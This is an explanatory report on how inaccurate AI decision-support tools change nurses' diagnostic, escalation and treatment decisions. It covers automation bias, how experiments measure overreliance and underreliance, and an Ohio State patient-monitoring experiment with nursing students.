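# How Wrong AI Recommendations Change Nurses' Diagnostic and Treatment Decisions

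## What nurses decide and what AI tools tell them

Hospitals now give nurses software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will get worse, classify wounds from photographs, suggest how urgently a new patient needs care, or propose a diagnosis and treatment. These tools are called augmentative AI because they supply a prediction, a recommendation or highlighted data, while the nurse makes the decision. They are a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they are making a decision. Good advice can bring a nurse to a sick patient sooner, but a nurse who follows bad advice may make a worse decision than they would have made without the tool. Researchers have begun to measure how often that happens.

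The world had 29.8 million nurses in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's release *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025). In *Developing a Best Practice Guideline for Clinical Practice*, an expert panel suggests that health organisations adopt AI-driven early warning systems to support nurses' decisions. The evidence for this is thin. In one of the reviews the panel drew on, all ten studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

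### Decisions at the bedside

Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A triage nurse assesses her and sets her urgency, which largely determines how long she waits for a doctor. She may get worse in the waiting room if the nurse sets it too low, and she goes ahead of someone sicker if the nurse sets it too high. The triage tools listed in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Nursing Clinical Decision‐Making*, a review of earlier reviews, predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed or intensive care.

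She has pneumonia and goes to a general ward. A nurse there measures her breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen every few hours and watches for deterioration. The early signs are often slight, such as a small drift in one of these numbers or mild confusion, and busy staff can easily miss them, as *Development and Validation of a NEWS2-Enhanced Multivariable Prediction Model for Clinical Deterioration* notes. Most acute hospital trusts in England combine the measurements into a score called NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. The woman's breathing rate of 22 adds two points, and her oxygen saturation of 95%, pulse of 96 and temperature of 38.3°C add one each. Her total of 5 is the threshold for an urgent review.

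*Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, the plan for a systematic review, cites a study in which that threshold caught 72% of the cases that ended in cardiac arrest, unplanned critical care or death within 24 hours. Staff had to evaluate about eight flagged cases to find one that ended that way. So even before AI was added, nurses were working with warnings that were usually false and sometimes missing.

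Whatever the score, the nurse has to decide whether to call a physician. This step, called escalation, is an important part of ward nursing because a nurse who cannot order a scan or change an antibiotic can still call someone who can. Nurses also make decisions about bedside care. The nurse finds a red patch on the woman's heel and presses it. If it stays red under the finger, it is probably an early pressure ulcer, and the nurse must judge how deep the damage goes, what dressing it needs and how often staff should turn her.

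Nurses also make treatment decisions, within limits set by a prescriber. The prescriber might instruct the nurse to withhold this woman's blood pressure tablet if her systolic pressure, the upper figure, drops below 100. When it is 104 and falling, the nurse is allowed to give the tablet but still has to decide whether doing so is sensible.

### Registered nurses, nurse practitioners and students

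Nurses differ in which of these decisions they may make. The International Council of Nurses (2025) ties a nurse's scope of practice to education, experience, competency, professional standards and lawful authority. Lawful authority differs from place to place, and lawmakers in the United States make fine distinctions about what nurses may do.

A registered nurse in the United States has completed a nursing programme and passed a licensing examination. NCSBN's *Model Act* (2021), a template law from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, lets registered nurses assess patients, make diagnoses or contribute to them, prescribe nursing interventions and carry out treatment that authorised providers have ordered. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Definitions* (2023) describes a registered nurse's power to diagnose as "distinct from a medical diagnosis". *Capabilities of computerized decision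 support systems supporting the nursing process* (Abi Khalil, Saab and colleagues, 2025) uses a stroke to explain the difference. The stroke is the medical diagnosis, while nursing diagnoses describe the patient's response to it, such as impaired verbal communication or a risk of falling.

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with graduate training and a further certification. Under the model law, they may establish a diagnosis, order and interpret tests, and prescribe drugs. *State Practice Environment*, a guide from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners, shows that in some states they do so under the authority of the nursing board alone. Other states restrict at least part of their practice, often by requiring a career-long agreement with another health provider or supervision by one. According to Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state*, 27 states and Washington,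 D.C., allowed full practice in 2026. The United States had 375,650 nurse practitioners that January, according to KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners*. Comparable roles are common abroad, and 62% of countries told the WHO that they had advanced practice nurses.

Nursing students are unlicensed, and the NCSBN template exempts them from licensing while they are enrolled. They treat real patients during their training, but under supervision, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*. An experiment on students therefore tests people who do not yet make decisions alone and have less experience to weigh against a computer's advice.

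The effect of a wrong recommendation depends partly on what the nurse is authorized to do. A nurse practitioner who accepts a mistaken treatment suggestion may be able to prescribe it immediately. For a registered nurse, the harm more often comes from not calling the physician, or from giving or withholding a dose under an existing order.

### The forms that advice takes

Tools also differ in how much judgement they leave to the nurse. Some show only a number. The ward screen might show that the woman has an 8% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within twelve hours, and the nurse has to decide what level of risk calls for action. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* concerns a Korean tool of this type, which uses deep learning to score the risk of cardiac arrest.

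Whoever configures alert software chooses a threshold in advance, and a message appears only when a patient crosses it. A nurse may read the absence of an alert as reassurance. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (Spoon, de Vroed and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a pilot of alerts for pressure-ulcer risk at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam.

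Software can also label an image. For example, a nurse photographs the woman's heel and the screen shows "stage 2 pressure ulcer". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a radiology experiment in which mammogram readers saw a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks.

Other systems give nurses a written diagnosis and suggest a treatment. Abi Khalil and colleagues found 21 hospital systems built around the nursing process, the cycle of assessing, diagnosing, planning, acting and evaluating that nurses learn in training. Seventeen proposed nursing diagnoses from recorded signs and risk factors, and 15 linked those diagnoses to interventions automatically. A nurse who recorded the woman's unsteady walk might get back "risk of fall", with advice to lower the bed and supervise her when she gets up. Only four of the systems had reached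 evaluation after implementation, and none of the published work analysed patient outcomes.

Finally, a tool may highlight data without giving a conclusion. Colonoscopy software marks a spot on the bowel wall that may be a growth, and the doctor decides whether it is one and what to do about it. A similar tool on a ward would colour the woman's last four breathing rates, 18, 20, 22 and 24, and leave the nurse to work out what they mean.

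The form of an AI tool's output may affect how easily a nurse can catch a mistake. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot is easy to check because the clinician only has to look at it, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a plausible reading of trials in physicians, but none of them tested it.

### Names for what goes wrong

Suppose that the woman really is developing sepsis. Her breathing rate has reached 24 and she no longer knows what day it is, but the software misses the change. The nurse would have phoned the physician on those signs alone, but because no alert appears, decides to check her again in four hours. This is an omission error, a failure to do something needed because the tool did not prompt it. Opportunities for such errors can be frequent. Sánchez cites an external test in which a sepsis model already running in hundreds of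 US hospitals missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes.

Now suppose the patient is recovering and a loose sensor has produced false readings. An alert recommends rapid intravenous fluid under the ward's sepsis protocol. The nurse can see that the patient is comfortable, and the notes record heart failure, which makes extra fluid dangerous. The nurse starts the fluid anyway. This is a commission error, a wrong action taken because the tool advised it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka applied the term both to people who follow a directive without checking it against other information and to people who follow it despite contrary signs.

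The word "commission" can mislead, because a commission error may consist of withholding treatment. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, counted a commission error whenever a medical student left out a safe medicine because of a false alert. The nurse would make the same kind of error by withholding the woman's antibiotic because of a mistaken allergy warning. Doing nothing after reading a displayed sepsis risk of 2% is harder to classify, because the nurse has received no prompt to act but has followed a reassuring figure.

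Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, as in both the missed sepsis and the needless fluid. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the woman has sepsis but the nurse dismisses the alert because the last three that night were false. Lyell and colleagues also observed underreliance, with students overriding correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios. Efforts to reduce overreliance may therefore increase underreliance, because a nurse who learns to doubt alerts may also doubt the correct ones.

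Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Lyell and colleagues use an older wording, in which people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a shortcut they use instead of looking carefully. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, because the nurse who waited four hours might have waited with no software on the ward. Researchers need to know how nurses decide unaided before they can attribute the error to the tool.

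### From the cockpit to the ward

Psychologists developed these ideas largely in aviation, where computers had taken over part of the work of watching instruments. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aided participants knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events, and aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without the aid. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of them.

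Excessive faith in the aid does not easily explain this, because participants put its reliability at about 81% when it was actually 94%. The aid also improved their overall performance. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 in the unaided group, so removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, found a similar tension in health care, where most research showed better performance with decision support but often overlooked the new errors it introduced.

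Hospitals usually address the risk of wrong advice by leaving the final decision to a person. This gives the nurse authority, but they still decide after seeing the output, which may already have influenced where they looked and which signs seemed worth a phone call. In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues told students to always double-check alerts and gave them a drug reference for doing so, but many still followed false alerts. For similar reasons, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether "the system advises, the clinician decides" describes real practice. It concludes that various measures can reduce automation bias but cannot reliably remove it, and that heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make it more likely. The prescribing experiment does not fully support the second conclusion, since neither interruptions nor more complex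 cases significantly changed the students' error rates.

Holding people accountable for the result may not help either. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, so it cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, which is a reason for caution about a clinician's later account of why they agreed with a tool.

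El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* that having a professional at the end of a workflow does not show that the review was informed, timely or independent. Nurses are personally responsible for their practice under their profession's ethical code, yet none of the 28 reports in that review examined accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

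## How experiments measure the effect of wrong advice

To measure the effect of a wrong recommendation, researchers have to know that it was wrong and what the clinician would have decided without it. Hospital records seldom show either, so researchers usually test clinicians on prepared cases with a reference answer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI advice. Twenty-nine used images or videos, and 12 used vignettes, which are short descriptions of real or invented patients. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and only three recruited nurses. Most of what researchers know about measuring reliance on AI advice therefore comes from experiments on physicians, and some comes from outside medicine.

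### Cases, planted errors and baselines

Treatment decisions usually have no factual answer, unlike questions such as whether a patient was alive two weeks later, so researchers ask experts to supply one. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on difficult sepsis cases, after five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Without AI, the physicians picked a treatment the panel considered optimal in only 47.1% of decisions, and they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. When competent people disagree this much, "wrong advice" means advice that the panel rated poorly, and another panel might have rated it differently.

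In 12 of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers controlled the advice and presented it as the output of an AI system. This let them choose which cases got wrong advice and how wrong it was. Researchers can instead run a real tool and wait for it to make mistakes. These mistakes are more realistic, but they may occur mostly in difficult cases, which people would often get wrong too.

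An experiment needs an unaided baseline, a measure of how well the same or comparable people decide on comparable cases without the AI tool. Sivaraman and colleagues hid the advice on one randomly chosen case per physician. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had one group of physicians answer before consulting an AI system and used those first answers as the baseline.

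The order of cases matters because participants get tired or improve with practice, and an early mistake by the tool may make them doubt its later advice. Everett and colleagues randomised the order. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. They prepared several versions of each experiment so that every pair of faces appeared under every condition.

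Researchers also have to decide what to tell participants about the tool's reliability. Everett and colleagues reminded physicians that the output could contain errors. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, told participants that an algorithm's predictions were as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's. Such statements affect the result. In an earlier experiment, Kokje and colleagues varied only the accuracy they claimed for an AI system, and participants followed it more often when the claimed accuracy was high.

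### Advice at once or after a first judgement

On a ward, a nurse may see an alert before reaching any conclusion. Experiments can reproduce this situation by showing the advice together with the case. They also reproduce the risk of anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards the first figure or label they see. This design cannot show what a particular participant would have decided without the advice, so researchers have to compare groups of people or sets of cases.

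Asking participants for a judgement before they see the AI's advice lets researchers compare each decision before and after the advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians wrote a prescription before they saw the AI's recommendation and changed it afterwards in 46% of trials. However, the extra step changes the task. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and a nurse responding to an alert does not normally write down a decision first.

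Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison was also flawed because the AI's opinion was supposed to be independent but sometimes appeared to follow the answers that physicians had just pasted in. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so we can learn little about wrong advice from the result.

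Kokje and colleagues examined wrong advice separately. In their last experiment, one condition showed the AI's prediction at once, while another showed it only if it contradicted the participant's first decision. Participants accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions when it appeared at once and in 0.9% when it came later. In a further 1.92% of decisions in the delayed condition, participants had already made the AI's mistake on their own, so no advice appeared. Including these, 2.82% of decisions in the delayed condition matched a wrong prediction, more than with immediate advice. The delay therefore seems to help only if researchers leave out the mistakes participants made before seeing any advice.

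### Counting agreement

In a hypothetical experiment, 40 nurses each read about one patient and decide whether to call the physician now or check again later. Twenty work alone, while an AI tool records its advice without showing it to them. The other 20 make a first decision, see the tool's advice and then make a final decision. In each group, the tool is right for 10 patients and wrong for 10.

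| Decisions that match the tool's advice | Tool right (10 decisions) | Tool wrong (10 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice hidden | 6 | 4 |
| Advice shown: first decision | 6 | 4 |
| Advice shown: final decision | 8 | 7 |

There are only two choices, so a nurse whose answer matches wrong advice has made an error. Nobody who agreed with the tool at first later switched to the other answer.

The false agreement rate is the share of wrong recommendations with which participants agree:

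False agreement rate = wrong recommendations agreed with ÷ all wrong recommendations shown = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%

Kokje and colleagues sort decisions into four outcomes by whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it. Here the nurses accepted right advice eight times and rejected it twice, so the underreliance rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. They accepted wrong advice seven times and rejected it three times, so the overreliance rate by this definition is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, the same as the false agreement rate.

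*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a stricter definition that counts only decisions where the first judgement differed from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that if a person already agrees with the tool, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. Three of the six nurses who initially disagreed with wrong advice switched to it, and two of the four who initially disagreed with right advice refused to switch.

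Strict overreliance = switches to wrong advice ÷ wrong recommendations that contradicted the first decision = 3 ÷ 6 = 50%

Strict underreliance = refusals of right advice ÷ right recommendations that contradicted the first decision = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

The same 20 nurses therefore have an overreliance rate of 70% or 50%, and an underreliance rate of 20% or 50%, depending on the definitions used, so readers cannot compare such figures across studies without checking the definitions. Looking at right and wrong advice together also helps. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The invented nurses did this badly, since they accepted 80% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

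An odds ratio compares the odds that nurses agree with the advice when they have seen it and when they have not. The odds are the number of nurses who agree divided by the number who disagree.

Odds ratio = odds of agreement when shown ÷ odds of agreement when hidden = (7 ÷ 3) ÷ (4 ÷ 6) = 3.5

A value of 1 would mean that seeing the wrong advice made no difference. The share of nurses who agreed rose from 40% to 70%, which is 1.75 times, so a value of 3.5 does not mean that nurses were 3.5 times as likely to agree. With so few nurses, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 0.5 to 22. That range includes 1, so an experiment of this size could not rule out that the advice had no effect.

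### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a risk or a dose, researchers can measure how far it moved:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose that four of the nurses who saw wrong advice also estimated the patient's risk of deteriorating, before and after seeing the tool's wrong figure of 10%. One moved from 50% to 30%, halfway to the tool's figure, so her weight of advice is (30 − 50) ÷ (10 − 50), or 0.5. She might still have called the physician. Another stayed at 40%, which gives 0, and a third dropped from 40% to 10%, which gives 1. The fourth said 10% both times, so the formula divides zero by zero and researchers leave her out, even though she agreed with the wrong figure. The average of the other three is 0.5.

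Bruun and colleagues used this measure with 283 palliative care clinicians, 116 of them nurses, who estimated whether patients with advanced cancer would survive another two weeks. Everyone received estimates from the same algorithm, but half believed that another clinician had made them. Nurses gave the advice an average weight of 0.46 when they thought it came from the algorithm and 0.32 when they thought it came from a doctor. These figures show how much the advice influenced nurses, but not whether they relied on it too much, because the analysis did not separate good estimates from bad ones.

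Asking people how much they trust a tool is a poor substitute for measuring how much its advice changes their decisions. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems on rapid triage decisions*, physicians deciding on intensive-care admission moved 34% of the way toward the advice, even though their median trust in the computer models was only 4 out of 10.

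### Why agreement is not the same as harm

Seven of the ten nurses who saw the wrong advice agreed with it, a false agreement rate of 70%, but the tool added three of those errors, or 30 percentage points. Four of the ten had made the same mistake before they saw the advice, and so did four of the ten nurses who never saw it.

Counting wrong answers on questions the AI got wrong can overstate the AI's effect, because people would get some of those questions wrong without its advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, used this count to calculate an "over-reliance" rate even for a control group that saw no AI suggestions. Participants who saw the suggestions had significantly higher rates, but only the difference between the groups can be due to the AI. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, participants submitted 34 wrong answers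 after seeing a wrong recommendation. They had already chosen 26 of these before seeing it, and in only two cases had they switched from a different answer.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the physician could see possible diagnoses from an AI assistant that was following the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant still ran, but the physician could not see its suggestions. Three other family physicians then judged the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had displayed the AI's suggestions.

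When a wrong AI diagnosis was visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI diagnosis was hidden, physicians still reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened without the advice, so the advice might explain about eight. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the odds ratio for agreement was 2.08 (95% interval 0.89 to 5.19), which is compatible with both no increase in the odds and a fivefold increase.

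The comparison has other weaknesses. The assistant worked from the live conversation, and physicians who could see its prompts may have asked different questions, so the 51 and 47 consultations may differ in more than what the assistant displayed. The physicians could not look anything up, though doing so might have helped them catch a wrong suggestion. The authors' affiliations include the assistant's maker. The assistant helped on the main outcome, with physicians including a correct diagnosis among their answers in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.

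Clinicians can agree with an AI more often without making visibly worse decisions. In the sepsis experiment, physicians chose the AI's recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they saw it, compared with 8.0% when they did not. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. Yet 56.3% of decisions made with a recommendation were optimal, which is no worse than the unaided result. If physicians had always followed the advice, only 31.8% would have been optimal. When a recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a better treatment close to the recommended one.

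The most direct measure of harm is the change in accuracy. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* reports accuracy before and after participants saw the AI's output. Wrong output lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

### The share of wrong advice, and feedback

Whether a tool appears to help can depend on how many errors researchers plant in its advice. In the invented example, the tool was wrong half the time. Nurses who saw its advice were right in 11 of 20 decisions (55%), and nurses who did not were right in 12 of 20 (60%), so the tool did harm. Suppose instead that the tool is wrong only one time in ten and that nurses respond to good and bad advice as before. They would be right in 80% of cases with good advice and 30% of cases with bad advice, or 75% overall. The tool would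 then appear to help, even though the nurses are no better at spotting its mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a tool that was right on 75% of trials. Some displays made participants agree with the tool more often, which raised their accuracy but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

However, people probably respond differently at different error rates. Kokje and colleagues describe research in which participants relied less on a less accurate system even though nobody had told them how accurate it was. Frequent planted errors may therefore make participants wary. A run of correct advice may instead increase their trust, and some researchers use one deliberately. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.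 Sánchez points out that this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in ordinary screening.

Realistic error rates can also make the effect of wrong advice hard to measure, because participants see few errors. The AI in the face-matching experiments was right 92.5% of the time, so each block of 40 trials contained only three wrong predictions. Kokje and colleagues suspected that three were too few to detect some of the differences they were looking for.

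Feedback after each case speeds up learning about a tool. In a face-matching experiment that Kokje and colleagues cite, participants who were told after every trial whether they were right came to rely more on an AI system that was repeatedly correct. None of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review gave clinicians feedback. On a ward, feedback is often late or missing, since a nurse who decides not to call for help may finish the shift before anyone knows whether that was a mistake.

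### Repeated use

The physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 18 minutes to finish, but a nurse might use the same tool every shift for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool.

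The immediate effect is the difference that advice makes when a person sees it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had the tool all along and people who are seeing it for the first time on the same day. The sum of the two is the global effect, which compares always having the tool with never having it. Suppose that on day 30, nurses without the tool make 60% of decisions correctly, nurses who receive it that day make 70% correctly, and nurses who have had it since day one make 64% correctly. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect is −6 and the global effect is +4. Reporting only the global effect would hide that most of the initial benefit had worn off.

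Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. A negative value means that using the tool has made people worse at deciding alone.

Many trials switch the advice on or off at random for each decision. This gives a biased estimate if behaviour changes with use, because participants see the advice on only some of their cases and never become fully used to it. For people who gradually agree with a tool more, Wang and Baiocchi show that the bias in a long trial approaches

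−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of decisions with advice, a is the tool's accuracy and b is the rise in the probability of agreement after constant use. If half of the decisions come with advice, the tool is right 75% of the time and b is 0.20, the bias is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20, or −0.05. The trial would understate the tool's effect on accuracy by 5 percentage points. That is an understated benefit, because agreeing more often with a mostly correct tool produces more correct decisions. The same model implies a greater danger when the advice is wrong. After constant use, people would agree with it 10 percentage points more often than the trial had shown.

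Cusacovich and colleagues randomised case by case. Each physician had the assistant in 7 to 15 of 20 consultations, so the study measured early and intermittent use. They checked whether the assistant's effect on accuracy changed as physicians worked through their cases, but the result was inconclusive.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of decisions. One group would have the tool throughout, one would never have it, one would start using it on staggered dates, and one would begin with it and lose it on staggered dates. Comparing these groups on the same day gives all the effects above.

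The design needs many participants. In simulations where automation bias grew with b at 0.10, the design needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation. With b at 0.20, about 175 were enough. The median study in Jackson and colleagues' review had 86. Researchers with a small group of nurses could give half of them the tool throughout, which avoids the bias but cannot separate first impressions from habit. Both approaches assume participants do not influence one another. Nurses on the same ward talk about their tools, so a hospital might have to randomise whole wards.

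## The patient-monitoring experiment with nursing students

In June 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, published an experiment on how people assess patients when an AI early warning tool is right and when it is badly wrong. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses. Accurate predictions improved the participants' assessments considerably, but the most misleading ones worsened them by an even larger amount.

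### What participants saw

Each participant worked through ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. A graphic showed each patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, arranged to help the viewer anticipate changes. Participants then rated their concern on a scale of 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), or 1 to 10, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by the three researchers. Higher concern for patients in an emergency and lower concern for the others counted as better performance.

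The researchers compared four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations highlighting data relevant to the patient's condition, and both together. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar.

If the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia had been one of the cases, a participant with both aids might have seen a reassuring red bar at 8% on the same screen as highlighted breathing rates rising from 18 to 24.

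The condition without AI is the baseline. It is somewhat artificial because participants had a purpose-built graphic that a nurse on an ordinary ward may not have.

### Gains from good predictions and losses from bad ones

AI Frontiers reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Ohio State University gives rounder figures of 50% to 60% better with more accurate predictions and over 100% worse when the algorithm was most wrong.

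A figure caption in AI Frontiers defines these percentages as the change in participants' concern relative to how well they distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. They are not error rates, so performance can be more than 100% worse. A figure is positive if concern moved in the right direction and negative if it moved in the wrong one. The article gives no formula for "how well" and does not explain what the two ends of each range represent. Readers therefore cannot convert the percentages into points on the concern scale or compare them with results in percentage points of accuracy.

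Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm struggled with some patients whom participants judged easily on their own. When participants saw misleading predictions for these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, even though a human check should work best when the person can reach the right answer alone.

AI Frontiers describes follow-on analyses suggesting that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right. The researchers conclude that the AI changed how participants thought, and that neither laziness nor a conscious decision to leave the work to the algorithm explains the results.

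A nurse who gives right and wrong predictions equal weight can still lose more from a wrong one than she gains from a right one. A hypothetical nurse who always moves halfway from her own rating to the tool's figure has a weight of advice of 0.5. Without AI, she would rate a patient in an emergency at 8 out of 10. If the tool predicts 90%, which she treats as a 9, she moves to 8.5 and gains half a point. If it predicts 10%, she drops to 4.5 and loses three and a half points. The loss is seven times the gain because her initial rating was already close to the right prediction and far from the wrong one.

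Participants who trusted good and bad predictions equally could therefore still have lost more from the bad ones than they gained from the good ones, on cases where their own judgement was good and the algorithm's was poor. It is difficult to tell from ratings whether seeing the prediction changed what they noticed in the chart or only moved their final rating closer to the prediction.

### Annotations and the red bar

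Adding the annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, even though they pointed participants to patient data they could check the prediction against. Performance fell sharply even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the effect of the annotations was "roundly overwhelmed" by the bar.

Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, according to AI Frontiers. Highlighting data can therefore do harm, by drawing attention to the wrong measurement or making an unimportant one look alarming. Replacing the percentage with highlights might reduce the damage from bad advice, but on this evidence it would also reduce the benefit of good advice.

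The experiment does not show why the percentage bar influenced participants more than the annotations did. One possible reason is that the percentage directly answered the question they were asked, while the annotations left them to interpret the data. But the percentage was also shown as a solid red block, and participants may have followed it partly because it was conspicuous. The four conditions cannot separate these explanations, but testing the same number in small grey type would help.

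The result also applies only to explanations that highlight patient data. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) presents it as evidence that explainable AI is not a guaranteed fix, because explanations did not consistently offset poor predictions. That conclusion is fair for highlighted data, but participants might have used an explanation differently if it had told them why the algorithm might be wrong about a particular patient, for example by warning that a laboratory result was missing.

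### Students in place of nurses

Only 12 participants (2.6%) were licensed nurses. If the researchers divided the conditions evenly, each case would have had about 115 ratings per condition, only three of them from licensed nurses. The analysis adjusted for clinical experience, but even with that adjustment, 12 people are too few to show how experienced nurses respond, so the results are about students.

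Experience does seem to help nurses recognize when patients are deteriorating. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four wards to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, where 2 or more meant they thought the patient was deteriorating. Reviewers later examined the records of 492 possible deteriorations the nurses had identified, and confirmed 79% of those identified by nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those identified by newer nurses.

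There is less agreement about whether experience protects people from wrong advice. AI Frontiers cites studies in which neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes. In other experiments, experienced people were misled less. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong output lowered qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, less than half the 9.6-point fall among students. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured automation bias with an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years' experience. It is reasonable to expect licensed nurses to do somewhat better than the Ohio State students, but how much better is unknown.

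Part of an experienced nurse's advantage may also depend on being in the room with the patient. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review, found that experienced nurses do not rely only on monitors, while novices often fail to see the significance of small changes in how a patient looks or behaves. A chart on a screen does not show these changes, so experienced nurses might have less of an advantage in an experiment like this one than on the ward.

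A more realistic setting would not necessarily improve people's judgement of patients. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, gave 34 experienced nurses and 63 students the same 25 scenarios twice, once on paper and once with a computerised mannequin that breathed audibly and moaned or spoke. Participants judged whether each patient was at risk of acute deterioration. Their answers matched the real patients' outcomes less closely with the mannequin, even though they had seen the scenarios on paper about a week earlier, which might have helped them. If nurses' unaided judgement is also less accurate on a ward than on a screen, they would have less accuracy to lose to a bad prediction there, but they might also rely on it more.

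The students' enrolment was connected to a course activity, so the researchers could reach students who might never volunteer for a study of AI. A drawback is that the students all came from one university. An American Nurses Foundation programme funded the experiment. Ohio State University's *American Nurses Foundation chooses 10 bold ideas to transform health care* (2022) announced a $1.5 million grant for using extended reality, AI and machine learning in nursing education, with Rayo leading the engineering side. Since the project was set up to bring AI into teaching, the researchers had no obvious reason to want a bad result for AI.

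### Cases on which the algorithm fails

The researchers chose the ten patients using a method they call Joint Activity Testing. It deliberately includes cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails, because a random sample of patients might contain no badly wrong predictions. As with the planted errors in the mammogram experiment, though, the results cannot show how often nurses would see such predictions on an ordinary shift. The researchers also developed the method and are building software for it, so they have some stake in results that show a need for it.

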